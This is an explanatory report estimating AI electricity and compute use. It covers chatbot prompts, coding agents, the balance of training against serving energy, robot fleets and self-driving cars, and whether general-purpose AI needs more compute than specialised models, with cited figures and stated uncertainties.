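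Reasoning can also raise the energy per token, depending on batching. Luo and colleagues found a difference of less than 1%, but their server handled one problem at a time. In a shared service, long answers take up more memory, so fewer fit in a batch and each token uses more energy.

### Estimates for a chatbot prompt

The best evidence comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used power readings from the machines that run the Gemini chatbot and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They put the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh:

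| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

The total leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. Counting only the AI chips would have given 0.14 Wh, so the choice of what equipment to count can alone change the result by a factor of 1.7. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

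Google's 0.24 Wh figure is an unusual kind of median. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Prompts to the models that use the most energy therefore barely affect the result, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate Gemini's total energy use.

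Other estimates for ordinary prompts are close to Google's, although they rest on weaker evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain the method. In the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference*, Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues estimated how many tokens a server of H100s could produce under realistic conditions and used that to calculate the energy per query. The IEA quotes their median as 0.34 Wh too.

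Ostrovsky's figure for a free chatbot in 2026 is higher, at around 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. That makes it suitable for estimating a person's total footprint, but it doesn't show that answering a prompt now takes more electricity than in 2025.

Many articles still repeat an older figure of 3 Wh, which Alex de Vries published in 2023. He assumed a 175-billion-parameter model running on A100s, and his result also depended on the prompt and answer lengths he assumed. In 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the figure with about 100 billion active parameters, newer H100s and more typical lengths, and got 0.3 Wh. The old figure was about ten times too high for ChatGPT in 2025, but it may have been less wrong when de Vries published it. Google reports that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies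 about 8 Wh in May 2024.

Google attributes a factor of 23 in that fall to changes in its models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping its machines busier. Because of how Google defines the median, moving the typical prompt to a smaller model would lower the figure sharply, even if the larger models were no more efficient than before.

### The IEA's figures for reasoning and agents

The IEA's 2026 report compares five kinds of use, mostly with results from AI Energy Score:

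| Use | GPU electricity |
|---|---|
| Text from a 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning off | 0.05 Wh |
| Text from a large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 Wh |
| Agent, reasoning off | 1.14 Wh |
| Text from the same 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning on | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent, reasoning on | 50 Wh |

The large model in the second row activates only 22 billion parameters per token, yet it used six times as much electricity as the 70-billion-parameter model, possibly because it gave longer answers or needed more chips. The number of active parameters is a poor guide to electricity use when models differ in other ways.

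These figures could be too low because they count only the GPUs. Ritchie suggests in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the full amount could be up to twice as high. The figures could also be too high because AI Energy Score runs prompts one at a time instead of in batches. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by Bistline and colleagues for the carbon-accounting firm Watershed, cites the Microsoft study's finding that benchmarks overstate the energy used in commercial services by 4 to 20 times. For the agent with reasoning, doubling 50 Wh and then dividing by 4 to 20 gives 5–25 Wh.

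The two agent figures are also calculations, not measurements. The IEA assumed a moderate task with four to six model calls and scaled up the energy by the number of tokens. Many coding tasks involve far more calls.

### Why agents use more

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as opening a file or running a test, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again before choosing the next step.

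If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more, the conversation is 108,000 tokens long by the fiftieth call. By then the model has read about 3 million tokens in total, because it re-reads the whole conversation at every call.

Real agents show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the solutions. The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chats about code, mostly because of repeated input. Token use varied by up to a factor of 30 between runs on the same problem. The most expensive runs, in which agents tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly, were no more likely to succeed than moderately expensive ones.

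Processing a thousand times the tokens can take less than a thousand times the electricity, because operators cache results from earlier calls so the model can skip prefill for text it has already processed. The largest uncertainty in energy estimates for agents is how much energy the cached text still takes.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) examined one engineer's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over ten weeks. Of nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% were cached text that the model read again, and only 0.4% were output. EcoLogits, a common estimator that ignores input, put electricity use for the whole period at about 10 kWh. The paper's own estimate was about 250 kWh, mainly because it assumes the chip reads the entire cached conversation from memory for every output token.

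That assumption is physically reasonable, but the amount of energy it implies is doubtful. The researchers checked their model against requests with 500 input tokens, whereas a typical call in this trace had more than 150,000. They acknowledge that their result is towards the high end of what is plausible.

Measurements on a smaller model point to a lower figure. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) estimated that a coding agent with about 3 billion active parameters uses 0.967 joules of GPU energy per output token, 0.03 per new input token and 0.0014 per cached input token. At those rates, cached text would account for about a fifth of the GPU energy in the engineer's ten weeks, compared with about 90% of the computing energy in Vartziotis and colleagues' model. The share could be higher for larger models or longer conversations. Estimates that ignore cached text are clearly too low, but nobody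 outside the AI companies knows by how much.

### Energy per agent task

| Source | What it covers | Basis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentStop* | A failed SWE-bench task, small model on a consumer device | Measured | 3 Wh |
| Couch | A median Claude Code session | Estimated from tokens | 41 Wh |
| Hausfather | An average prompt to Claude Code | Estimated from tokens | 150 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | An average task in Claude Code | Modelled, two methods | 13 or 330 Wh |
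| Luo and colleagues | A SWE-bench task, 27-billion-parameter model on a server | Measured | 830 Wh |

The lowest and highest figures were measured on the same benchmark but differ by a factor of nearly 280. Pham and colleagues' *AgentStop* (2026) used a model that activates about 3 billion parameters per token, on a device that drew around 20 W for 8–10 minutes. The server in Luo and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,406 W for about 35 minutes. Its GPUs were nearly idle whenever the agent ran a test or a command, but the rest of the machine kept drawing power.

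A commercial service would give those GPUs other users' work in the meantime. If the server had produced the agent's output as efficiently as it produced batched chat answers, the task would have used about 13 Wh instead of 830 Wh. Long conversations take up more memory than short chats, so the true figure for this model on a busy server is probably between the two.

The low figure also understates the energy needed per solved problem, because the small model solved only 18.8% of the problems. If successful and failed attempts used the same energy, each solved problem would have taken about 16 Wh. A larger model that succeeds more often could therefore compare better with the small one per solved problem than per attempt.

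The estimates for Claude Code are based on logs of actual use. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates the energy for each type of token from published figures for chatbot queries and applies it to Couch's own sessions. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather applied a similar method to eight weeks of his own use, in which 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that this used 170 kWh, with a range of 70–330 kWh, assuming that cached text takes 10% as much energy as new input because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it.

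Couch's and Hausfather's estimates are similar per token. Couch's median session had 592,000 tokens, which works out to about 70 Wh per million tokens, compared with about 53 Wh for Hausfather. This suggests that the number of tokens explains most of the difference between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 150 Wh. The agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right, since both relied on published energy factors that nobody has checked against Anthropic's own machines.

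Using several agents for one job tends to increase total electricity use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups on 15 combinations of software task and hardware. The set-up without an agent used the least energy in 11 of them, and the multi-agent set-up never used the least.

Agents can also work for hours unattended, and one person can run several at once, whereas someone chatting has to read each answer and type the next question, which limits use. Hausfather averaged 3 kWh a day, a tenth of what an American home uses, and reached 11 kWh on a day when he ran several agents in parallel. By Ostrovsky's figures, a household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to increase its electricity use by 1%.

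### Why total use rises as tasks get cheaper

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Both can be true if people use AI for much more work. If energy per task fell tenfold, the amount of work would have to grow 15-fold for electricity use to grow by half, assuming that electricity use for training and everything else also grew by half.

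The tenfold figure may be too high as a general rule. The IEA also reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months and that chips do 30–40% more computation per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the energy needed for the same performance by a factor of about four a year. Better batching and caching would save more, but how much is unknown. With a fourfold saving, the work would have to grow only sixfold.

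More people are using AI, and many of them are giving it harder tasks. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. The shift to harder tasks could increase electricity use even more than the growth in users. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which would use 0.85 GWh at 0.34 Wh each. If people also started one 100 Wh agent task for every hundred prompts, those tasks would use 2.5 GWh a day, about three times as much as all the prompts.

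A rebound occurs when energy savings lead to more use, and economists call it the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the savings. Hausfather and the IEA apply the idea to AI. Lower costs surely encourage use, but people also use agents because the models have become good enough to finish useful work. The available figures can't separate the two causes. This matters for forecasts because if better models are the main cause, use could keep growing even if efficiency stopped improving.

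### How long serving takes to match training

The energy for training a model is a one-off cost, while the energy for serving it grows with every prompt. The time until they are equal is:

days = training energy ÷ (energy per query × queries per day)

Training Grok 4 used an estimated 310 GWh. At 0.34 Wh per prompt, that is enough energy for about 910 billion prompts, or 365 days of use at ChatGPT's rate of 2.5 billion prompts a day. This comparison is hypothetical, since Grok has never had as many users as ChatGPT. At 100 million prompts a day, using the same amount of energy would take 25 years, and developers would replace the model long before then.

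Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh would shorten the 365 days to about 207, but using it here would be a mistake because it already includes a share of development energy. Training would then be counted on both sides of the comparison.

The next table adds agents, again assuming one agent task for every hundred prompts. The last column multiplies the training energy by ten to roughly account for all research compute, since final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

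| Use | Electricity per day | Time to match final run (310 GWh) | Time to match all research (3,100 GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion prompts at 0.34 Wh | 0.85 GWh | 1 year | 10 years |
| 25 million agent tasks at 10 Wh | 0.25 GWh | 3.4 years | 34 years |
| 25 million agent tasks at 100 Wh | 2.5 GWh | 4 months | 3.4 years |
| Prompts, plus agent tasks at 100 Wh | 3.35 GWh | 3 months | 2.5 years |

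The value used for energy per agent task changes the result tenfold, and the estimates above don't show which value is closer to typical use. The last column is probably too high for xAI, because its main site could barely have used that much electricity in a year.

Carbon accountants also need to know how many tokens a model processes in its lifetime to divide its training emissions among its users, but no frontier developer discloses that number. In Bistline and colleagues' example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model, training makes up 32–56% of the emissions, depending on the lifetime token count. In *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Llopis-Garcia (2026) found that counting all model development instead of only final training raised total emissions per token by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9.

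A break-even date that includes all research is somewhat misleading, because research continues after a model is released. Comparing yearly rates makes more sense. To match 3,100 GWh of research a year, a developer would need to use 8.5 GWh a day on serving, equivalent to 25 billion ordinary prompts or 85 million agent tasks at 100 Wh each.

OpenAI may already have reached that level in 2025. At a typical load factor, its disclosed capacity implies that it used roughly 7–8 TWh that year. About half of its compute spending went to inference, so if electricity use was split the same way, inference used around 10 GWh a day. At 0.34 Wh each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would account for only about a tenth of that. Longer reasoning, agents, images, video and business customers' software presumably used most of the rest.

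## How much compute and power robots and self-driving vehicles need

Training a robot model takes far less compute than training a frontier model. In August 2025, the training compute trend for robot models that handle objects was about a hundredth of the frontier trend, and the gap is much wider counting only the robot-specific part of the training. The total energy needed to run the models depends on how many machines use them. A million warehouse robots might use about 80 MW for onboard computing. A billion self-driving cars could use around 300 TWh a year, twice as much as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

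### How developers build a robot model

Most current robot models start from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. This model has already learned from internet data what a mug looks like and what "put the mug in the sink" means. A robotics company then trains it further on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images and instructions with the robots' movements. The result is a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements.

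Many designs add a second, smaller network to produce the movements. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its π0.7 model on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3 and added an 860-million-parameter "action expert", according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Both networks are much smaller than frontier models.

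Other developers start from a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, for example after a robot moves its arm. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, presents a family of such models that handle text, images, video, sound and actions together. Developers can adapt them to robots or vehicles.

The adaptation can take very little compute. In *Adapting Video Models for Robot Control via Motion-guided Asymmetric Prediction* (2026), researchers adapted Cosmos 3 to 24 simulated tabletop tasks in 14.7 hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs. That is 59 chip-hours and roughly 75 kWh, including servers and cooling, which is less than an average American home uses in three days. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 500,000 times as many chip-hours. But so little training was enough only because Nvidia had already trained Cosmos 3.

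### The 100-fold gap

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier models were trained with about 100 times as much compute as leading robot models. It collected robot models that their developers had tested on real manipulation tasks, such as folding laundry, and estimated the training compute of 26 of them. It fitted a trend line to the 14 leading models, those that ranked among the five largest to date when they came out, and did the same for frontier models in all fields. The estimate compares the two lines on 6 August 2025.

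Training compute for robot models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, close to the growth rate for frontier models, so robot models were not catching up.

The gaps between individual models are wider than the gap between the lines. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest frontier model in the comparison:

| Robot model | Released | Training compute | Grok 4 used this many times more |
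|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² FLOP | 8,200 |
| GR00T-N1.5, Nvidia | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 860 |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted by Meta | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 360 |
| PaLM-SayCan, Google | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 200 |

The fitted line for robot models stood at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, above the training compute of every robot model in the data from that year. Two systems from 2022, PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, raise the line. Both used Google's PaLM, then one of the largest language models, to choose the robot's next step, and Epoch AI included all of PaLM's training compute in their totals. Fitting the line to only the other 12 models would roughly double the gap, to about 200-fold.

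The line is based on so few models that the gap could also be smaller. The top of the line's 90% range is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would reduce the gap to about 20-fold, so "about 100" is best read as tens to hundreds.

Epoch AI also left out many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. Gemini Robotics derives from Google's general-purpose Gemini models, so it might be much closer to the frontier than anything in the table. Epoch AI looked for evidence of larger robot training runs up to July 2025 but found nothing convincing.

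### How the gap changes with the counting rule

Epoch AI's rule counts all the compute used to train every parameter that affects the robot's actions, including training done for earlier models. The count for Google's RT-2 therefore includes the training of PaLI-X, a vision-language model, and of the image model and language model that PaLI-X was built on. The rule leaves out the compute for running simulations and generating training data. Epoch AI treats frontier models the same way.

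Nvidia's two GR00T models show how much this matters:

| What counts | Model | Compute | Grok 4 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-specific training only | GR00T-N1.5 | about 10²³ FLOP | 5,000 |
| The same, plus inherited pretraining (Epoch AI's rule) | GR00T-N1.5 | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 860 |
| Epoch AI's rule | GR00T-N1 | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3,600 |
| The same, plus training the largest Cosmos world model | GR00T-N1 | about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 |

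The first row is the largest robot-specific effort that Epoch AI found, although it could isolate the robot-specific part for only 10 of the 26 models. The last row adds a world model because Nvidia used its Cosmos models to generate training data for GR00T-N1, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Attributing all of that compute to one robot model overstates what the model needed, since Cosmos has many other uses. A fair comparison would also have to include the compute used to generate any synthetic training data for Grok 4.

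The robot-specific training uses very little electricity. Training Llama 3.1 405B used about 1 GWh per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the robot-specific training of GR00T-N1.5 would have used about 0.1 GWh, as much as nine American homes use in a year, and its whole training history about 0.6 GWh. Spread over a month, 0.1 GWh is an average draw of 140 kW, about a thousandth of Grok 4's. The real figures could be a few times higher if the robot training used its chips less efficiently than Meta did.

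Under Epoch AI's rule, the gap can also disappear without any additional robot training. PaLM was a frontier model when Google announced it in April 2022. Four months later Google connected it to a robot, and under this rule the robot system had used as much compute as a frontier model.

*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), notes that Figure has connected its humanoid robots to OpenAI's models to help them keep track of what they are doing. Elon Musk has described Grok as a future coordinator for Tesla's Optimus robots. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra could soon be quite competent at controlling robots in general.

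For now, frontier models seem better at giving robots high-level commands than at controlling their movements directly. Anthropic found that each generation of models improves most consistently when giving such commands. With humanoids, the hardest robots to control, the models make progress only if another trained model handles the low-level movement. A robot that works this way runs a small model on board and uses a very large one that runs elsewhere.

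### Is data the real limit?

Google DeepMind and Nvidia train much larger models of other kinds, so a shortage of chips probably isn't what keeps their robot models small. Epoch AI concludes that larger training runs wouldn't help much under current conditions, mainly because there is too little robot data. Its evidence is mostly the opinions of robotics experts, given in private correspondence and public talks.

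Robot training data is scarce because it often comes from people steering robots by remote control, and one robot can't record more than 24 hours of data a day. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that people had already put on the internet. Videos of people using their hands are plentiful, but they don't show what a robot's motors should do.

A rough calculation shows how a lack of data limits training compute. Generalist, another American start-up, trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects, which it describes as far more than other large robotics datasets had in November 2025. If each recording came from one 640 × 480 camera at 24 frames a second, and Generalist compressed the video as much as Cosmos 3 does, each second would become 1,800 tokens and the whole collection about 1.7 trillion. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass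 through them would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 7,000 times less than training Grok 4 took. More cameras or repeated passes would raise the figure, but hardly by a factor of thousands. To use frontier-scale compute, Generalist would need a far larger model, which would generally need more data to be worth training.

The broadest study of what improves robot models is by Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. They went through 327 papers and looked for experiments in which researchers had varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute. They fitted each set of results to a power law, which in its simplest form is:

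error = (constant ÷ resource)^exponent

The error of language models falls as a power law of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%. A larger exponent would mean a faster fall. Sartor and Thompson found that robot performance also follows power laws and improves considerably faster than language performance as resources grow.

The finding for compute is much less well supported than the finding for data, because only one of the papers had varied compute, while 26 had varied the data and 22 the model size. It is therefore not a strong reason for robot developers to simply use more compute. One earlier experiment cited alongside these results found exponents of 0.45–0.84 for the number of different objects and places in the training data, so ten times the variety would cut the error by 64–86%. Another, on world models and software agents, found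 exponents of 0.03–0.31 for compute, so ten times the compute would cut the error by 7–51%. The two experiments measured different kinds of error, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) observes that new frontier models don't usually lead to better robots. It explains that robot developers use small language models because these are already good enough for their part of the job. Once a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a better command of language won't necessarily make the robot's arm move better. If the compute used to train the language model were the bottleneck, one would expect developers to switch to larger models as soon as they could.

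Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks. In most of the demonstrations they reviewed, developers had fine-tuned the robot for one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence collected up to nine hours of data for most of the tasks in one set of demonstrations, including turning a key in a lock, but its robots succeeded only about half the time. Too little variety in the training data would explain poor transfer, though Rivière and Denain didn't test whether more compute would help.

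Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* takes the opposite view, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By November 2025 the company was adding over 10,000 hours of recordings a week. Yet its experiments showed that the model's errors kept falling as the data grew, so more data was still useful. Generalist also has a commercial interest in the claim.

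The same experiments showed that compute can also become a limit. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as Generalist gave them more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving. A developer who solves the data problem will therefore want larger models and longer training runs, and the compute gap with frontier AI could narrow quickly.

Developers can also use compute to make up for missing data. According to Nvidia's *R²D²*, the company developed GR00T-N1.5 in 36 hours with synthetic data from a world model, instead of collecting data by hand for months. Epoch AI's rule doesn't count the compute used to generate that data, so if this approach spreads, robotics could use much more compute while the measured gap stays the same. However, some physical effects, such as friction, are hard to simulate accurately, so a robot that practises only in simulation may fail when it handles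 real objects.

Data is probably the main reason robot models are small, but a robot's hardware matters too. A robot has to react in a fraction of a second, often using an onboard computer that runs on the robot's battery. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to process those 1,800 video tokens every second. At 35% utilisation, that would fully occupy an H100, which draws 700 W, not counting the rest of the computer. Developers can skip frames or send the work to a data centre, but either could slow the robot's reactions. They therefore have little reason to train a model that is too large for the robot to run.

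### Has the gap narrowed since 2025?

Robot training has grown. Generalist's GEN-1, from April 2026, used more compute than GEN-0 and was trained on over half a million hours of recordings, all from devices that people wore while they worked. Generalist trained about 99% of its parameters from scratch and describes vision-language training as a "crutch" for developers without enough robot data. Because almost none of such a model comes from earlier training, nearly all of its compute counts as robot-specific.

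Its successor has been training for much longer. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that pretraining had run continuously for over eight months and that the model was still improving. The announcement doesn't include the training FLOP or the number of chips. Eight months on 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any robot model in Epoch AI's 2025 data. With 100 chips, it would be about the same as GR00T-N1.5.

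Firmer figures are available for Cosmos 3, whose training speed Nvidia measured at 673 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 2,048 GB200 chips. At that speed, the cluster could perform 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, more than the total for the largest robot-specific effort Epoch AI had found a year earlier. It would need more than 11 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

If frontier compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year after August 2025, a robot model would need about 1.5–2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026 to keep the gap at 100-fold. The Cosmos cluster would take four to five months to do that much computation. A run of that length is possible, so the gap could have narrowed for world models that developers also use in robots. It has more likely widened for vision-language-action models like π0.7, with fewer than 5 billion parameters.

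The 100-fold figure doesn't apply to self-driving vehicles, because Epoch AI's data cover only manipulation, and Sartor and Thompson also excluded papers that were only about navigation. Driving is less likely to face the same data shortage, because cars can record while people drive them. American vehicles spend an average of 0.79 hours a day on the road, so a million cars with cameras could record more hours in one day than GEN-1's entire dataset contains. Most of those hours would be uneventful, and companies might keep only a small part. Still, if a shortage of data holds back robot models, companies such as Tesla, Waymo and Wayve could have reason to use considerably more compute for driving models.

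More compute doesn't guarantee better results on a specialised task, however. On Nvidia's tests of reasoning about driving scenes, the largest Cosmos 3 model scored 79.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, scored 47.2. Gemini scored higher on general questions, 77.5 to 73.7. Nvidia chose the tests and trained Cosmos for this kind of work, so its lead may not be as large on other driving tests or in actual driving.

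### The electricity used by a robot fleet

Once robots are at work, the electricity for their computing is:

energy = computer power × hours of use × number of machines + cloud inference

Computer power here means only the power used by the processors that run the software. It excludes the motors, which often use much more, because a robot needs them whether AI or a conventional program controls it. Dividing a battery's capacity by its running time gives the average power of the whole machine, so it is a poor guide to the power used for AI.

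If a hypothetical fleet of a million robots worked 20 hours a day and each had a 100 W computer, the computers would use 2 GWh a day. That is 0.73 TWh a year, or an average of 83 MW, roughly a tenth of what Stargate Abilene would average at a typical load factor. Charging losses might add another 10%. The 100 W figure is an assumption. The fleet size and hours are based on Rivière and Denain, who report that Amazon has more than a million robots and use a 20-hour day to illustrate how a slow robot can make up for its lack of speed. Most of Amazon's robots have limited autonomy and probably need little computing, so the example assumes more capable machines.

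The size of the fleet determines how soon its energy use overtakes that of training:

| Robots | Onboard computing per day | Time to match GR00T-N1.5's full training (0.6 GWh) | Time to match Grok 4's training (310 GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MWh | 10 months | over 400 years |
| 100,000 | 0.2 GWh | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1 million | 2 GWh | 7 hours | 5 months |

A small robotics company could use more electricity for training than all of its robots use in most of a year. Training a model like GR00T-N1.5 would use very little electricity compared with a robot fleet the size of Amazon's. Every figure in the table depends on the 100 W assumption. At 50 W, the times would double.

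Cloud inference could change the total much more. Suppose each robot sent a request to a model in a data centre once a minute, and each request used 0.34 Wh, the estimate for an ordinary chatbot prompt. Its 1,200 daily requests would use about 0.4 kWh, compared with 2 kWh for its onboard computer. At one request a second, the cloud would use over 24 kWh a day per robot, and a million robots would need an average of about 1 GW. A short command might take less energy than a chatbot's answer, while a request with several camera images might take more. The share of computation done on board may therefore affect total energy use more than the efficiency of the robot's own chip.

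### A billion self-driving cars

The best-known estimate for vehicles comes from *Data Centers on Wheels*, by the MIT researchers Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022). They calculated emissions by multiplying the number of fully self-driving cars by the power of the onboard computer, the hours of driving and the emissions per unit of electricity. If a billion of these cars each drove for an hour a day with a computer that drew 840 W, the computers would cause as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did in 2018.

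That comparison concerns emissions, and the one for electricity comes out differently. The cars would use 307 TWh a year, while the paper puts data centres at 205 TWh in 2018. The figures conflict because the paper's data-centre emissions imply about 0.68 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, and its figure for the cars implies about 0.46 kg. Measured by electricity, the cars would draw level at a much lower power:

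| Computer power per car | Electricity for a billion cars, one hour a day | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 425 W | 155 TWh a year | AI-focused data centres in 2025 |
| 560 W | 205 TWh a year | All data centres in 2018 |
| 840 W | 307 TWh a year | The paper's break-even point for emissions |
| 1,330 W | 485 TWh a year | All data centres in 2025 |

The computer's power is the weakest input to the estimate, because companies don't publish what their systems draw on the road. Sudhakar and colleagues ran a set of neural networks on an ordinary Nvidia graphics card and scaled the result to a more efficient chip for cars. In their lightest scenario, a car has about eight cameras and performs about ten tasks on each image, 60 times a second. If 95% of the world's 1.2 billion vehicles did this, running their computers would produce about twice the emissions of data centres in 2018, which implies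 that each computer draws roughly 1.8 kW. A real system might need less power, since engineers can design chips for this work, or more, since the estimate covers only the neural networks.

With the study's average inputs (1.14 billion self-driving vehicles, 0.79 hours of driving a day and 0.471 kg of emissions per kWh), the vehicles' computers would match the 2018 emissions of data centres if each drew 0.9 kW. The 1.2 kW threshold in the paper's summary appears to be the level below which 90% of the break-even points fall, so cars with 1.2 kW computers would exceed the 2018 level in most scenarios. To stay under it in 90% of scenarios, the computers would need to draw about 0.7 kW or less.

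Moving a self-driving car takes far more electricity than running its computer. An electric car that uses 17 kWh per 100 km and averages 50 km/h draws about 8.5 kW for propulsion, about ten times as much as an 840 W computer. A billion such cars would use about 3,100 TWh a year for propulsion. The computer's share rises in slow traffic, because propulsion energy depends mostly on distance, while the computer's energy use depends on the trip's duration. At 20 km/h, with the same propulsion energy per kilometre, the computer would add about 25% to the energy used for propulsion.

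Sudhakar and colleagues left out the cars' sensors, the manufacture of the computers and the training of the models. Sharing cars would mean making far fewer computers, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the electricity used for computing, since 100 million cars that drive ten hours a day use as much as a billion that drive one hour a day.

A billion self-driving cars is a distant prospect, and smaller fleets need very little power for computing. Ten thousand robotaxis with 1 kW computers, on the road for 15 hours a day, would use 55 GWh a year, less than a fifth of the estimate for training Grok 4. But the fleet could easily grow faster than its chips improve. Sudhakar and colleagues found that the efficiency of car computers was doubling every 2.8 years. If the computing work per car doubled every three years and 95% of vehicles drove themselves by 2050, efficiency would have to double every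 1.1 years to keep the computers' emissions at the level of data centres in 2018. Engineers might also use some of the efficiency gains to improve safety, for instance by running a network twice as often once each run takes half as long.

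## Whether general-purpose AI needs far more compute than specialised AI

Training a frontier general-purpose model takes far more compute than training a typical specialised model. The claim that general-purpose AI needs far more compute is weaker beyond single training runs, because AI for products uses a large share of the world's chips, many specialised models start from a general one, and the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it.

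### The case for the claim

Most of the progress in general-purpose models has come from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) examined whether leading developers owe their results to private techniques or to compute. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The compute used for frontier models grew about 5,000-fold over the period studied. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also found that added compute improved language models more than better algorithms did between 2012 and 2023.

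These results are statistical, and companies that buy more chips probably also hire more researchers and collect better data, so some of the effect attributed to compute may come from those. Scale may also raise scores more on an exam in many subjects than on a test of one skill. Among smaller models, Mertens found that some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others, so a company that doesn't need to lead may be able to use much less compute.

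A frontier developer also needs compute to find out what works, which is why final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that checking whether a new method still works at large scale takes a lot of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that adapts a known design to inspect factory parts can skip much of this exploration. The size of the saving is unclear because specialised developers rarely publish their research budgets.

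Narrow skills can also fit into small models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models as the starting point:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
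| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored not far above chance on GPQA, where each question has four options. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. A model that only has to solve problems like those in MATH can therefore need much less compute than one that must also answer questions in chemistry and biology.

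In the AIME column, however, the smallest model scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1, even though AIME also tests only mathematics. A narrow task can still be hard. Driving is a single task, and automating it has taken the industry many years. The compute a specialised model needs depends on how hard its task is, how well it must perform, and how many other abilities it can do without.

### Recommenders use as much compute as some frontier developers

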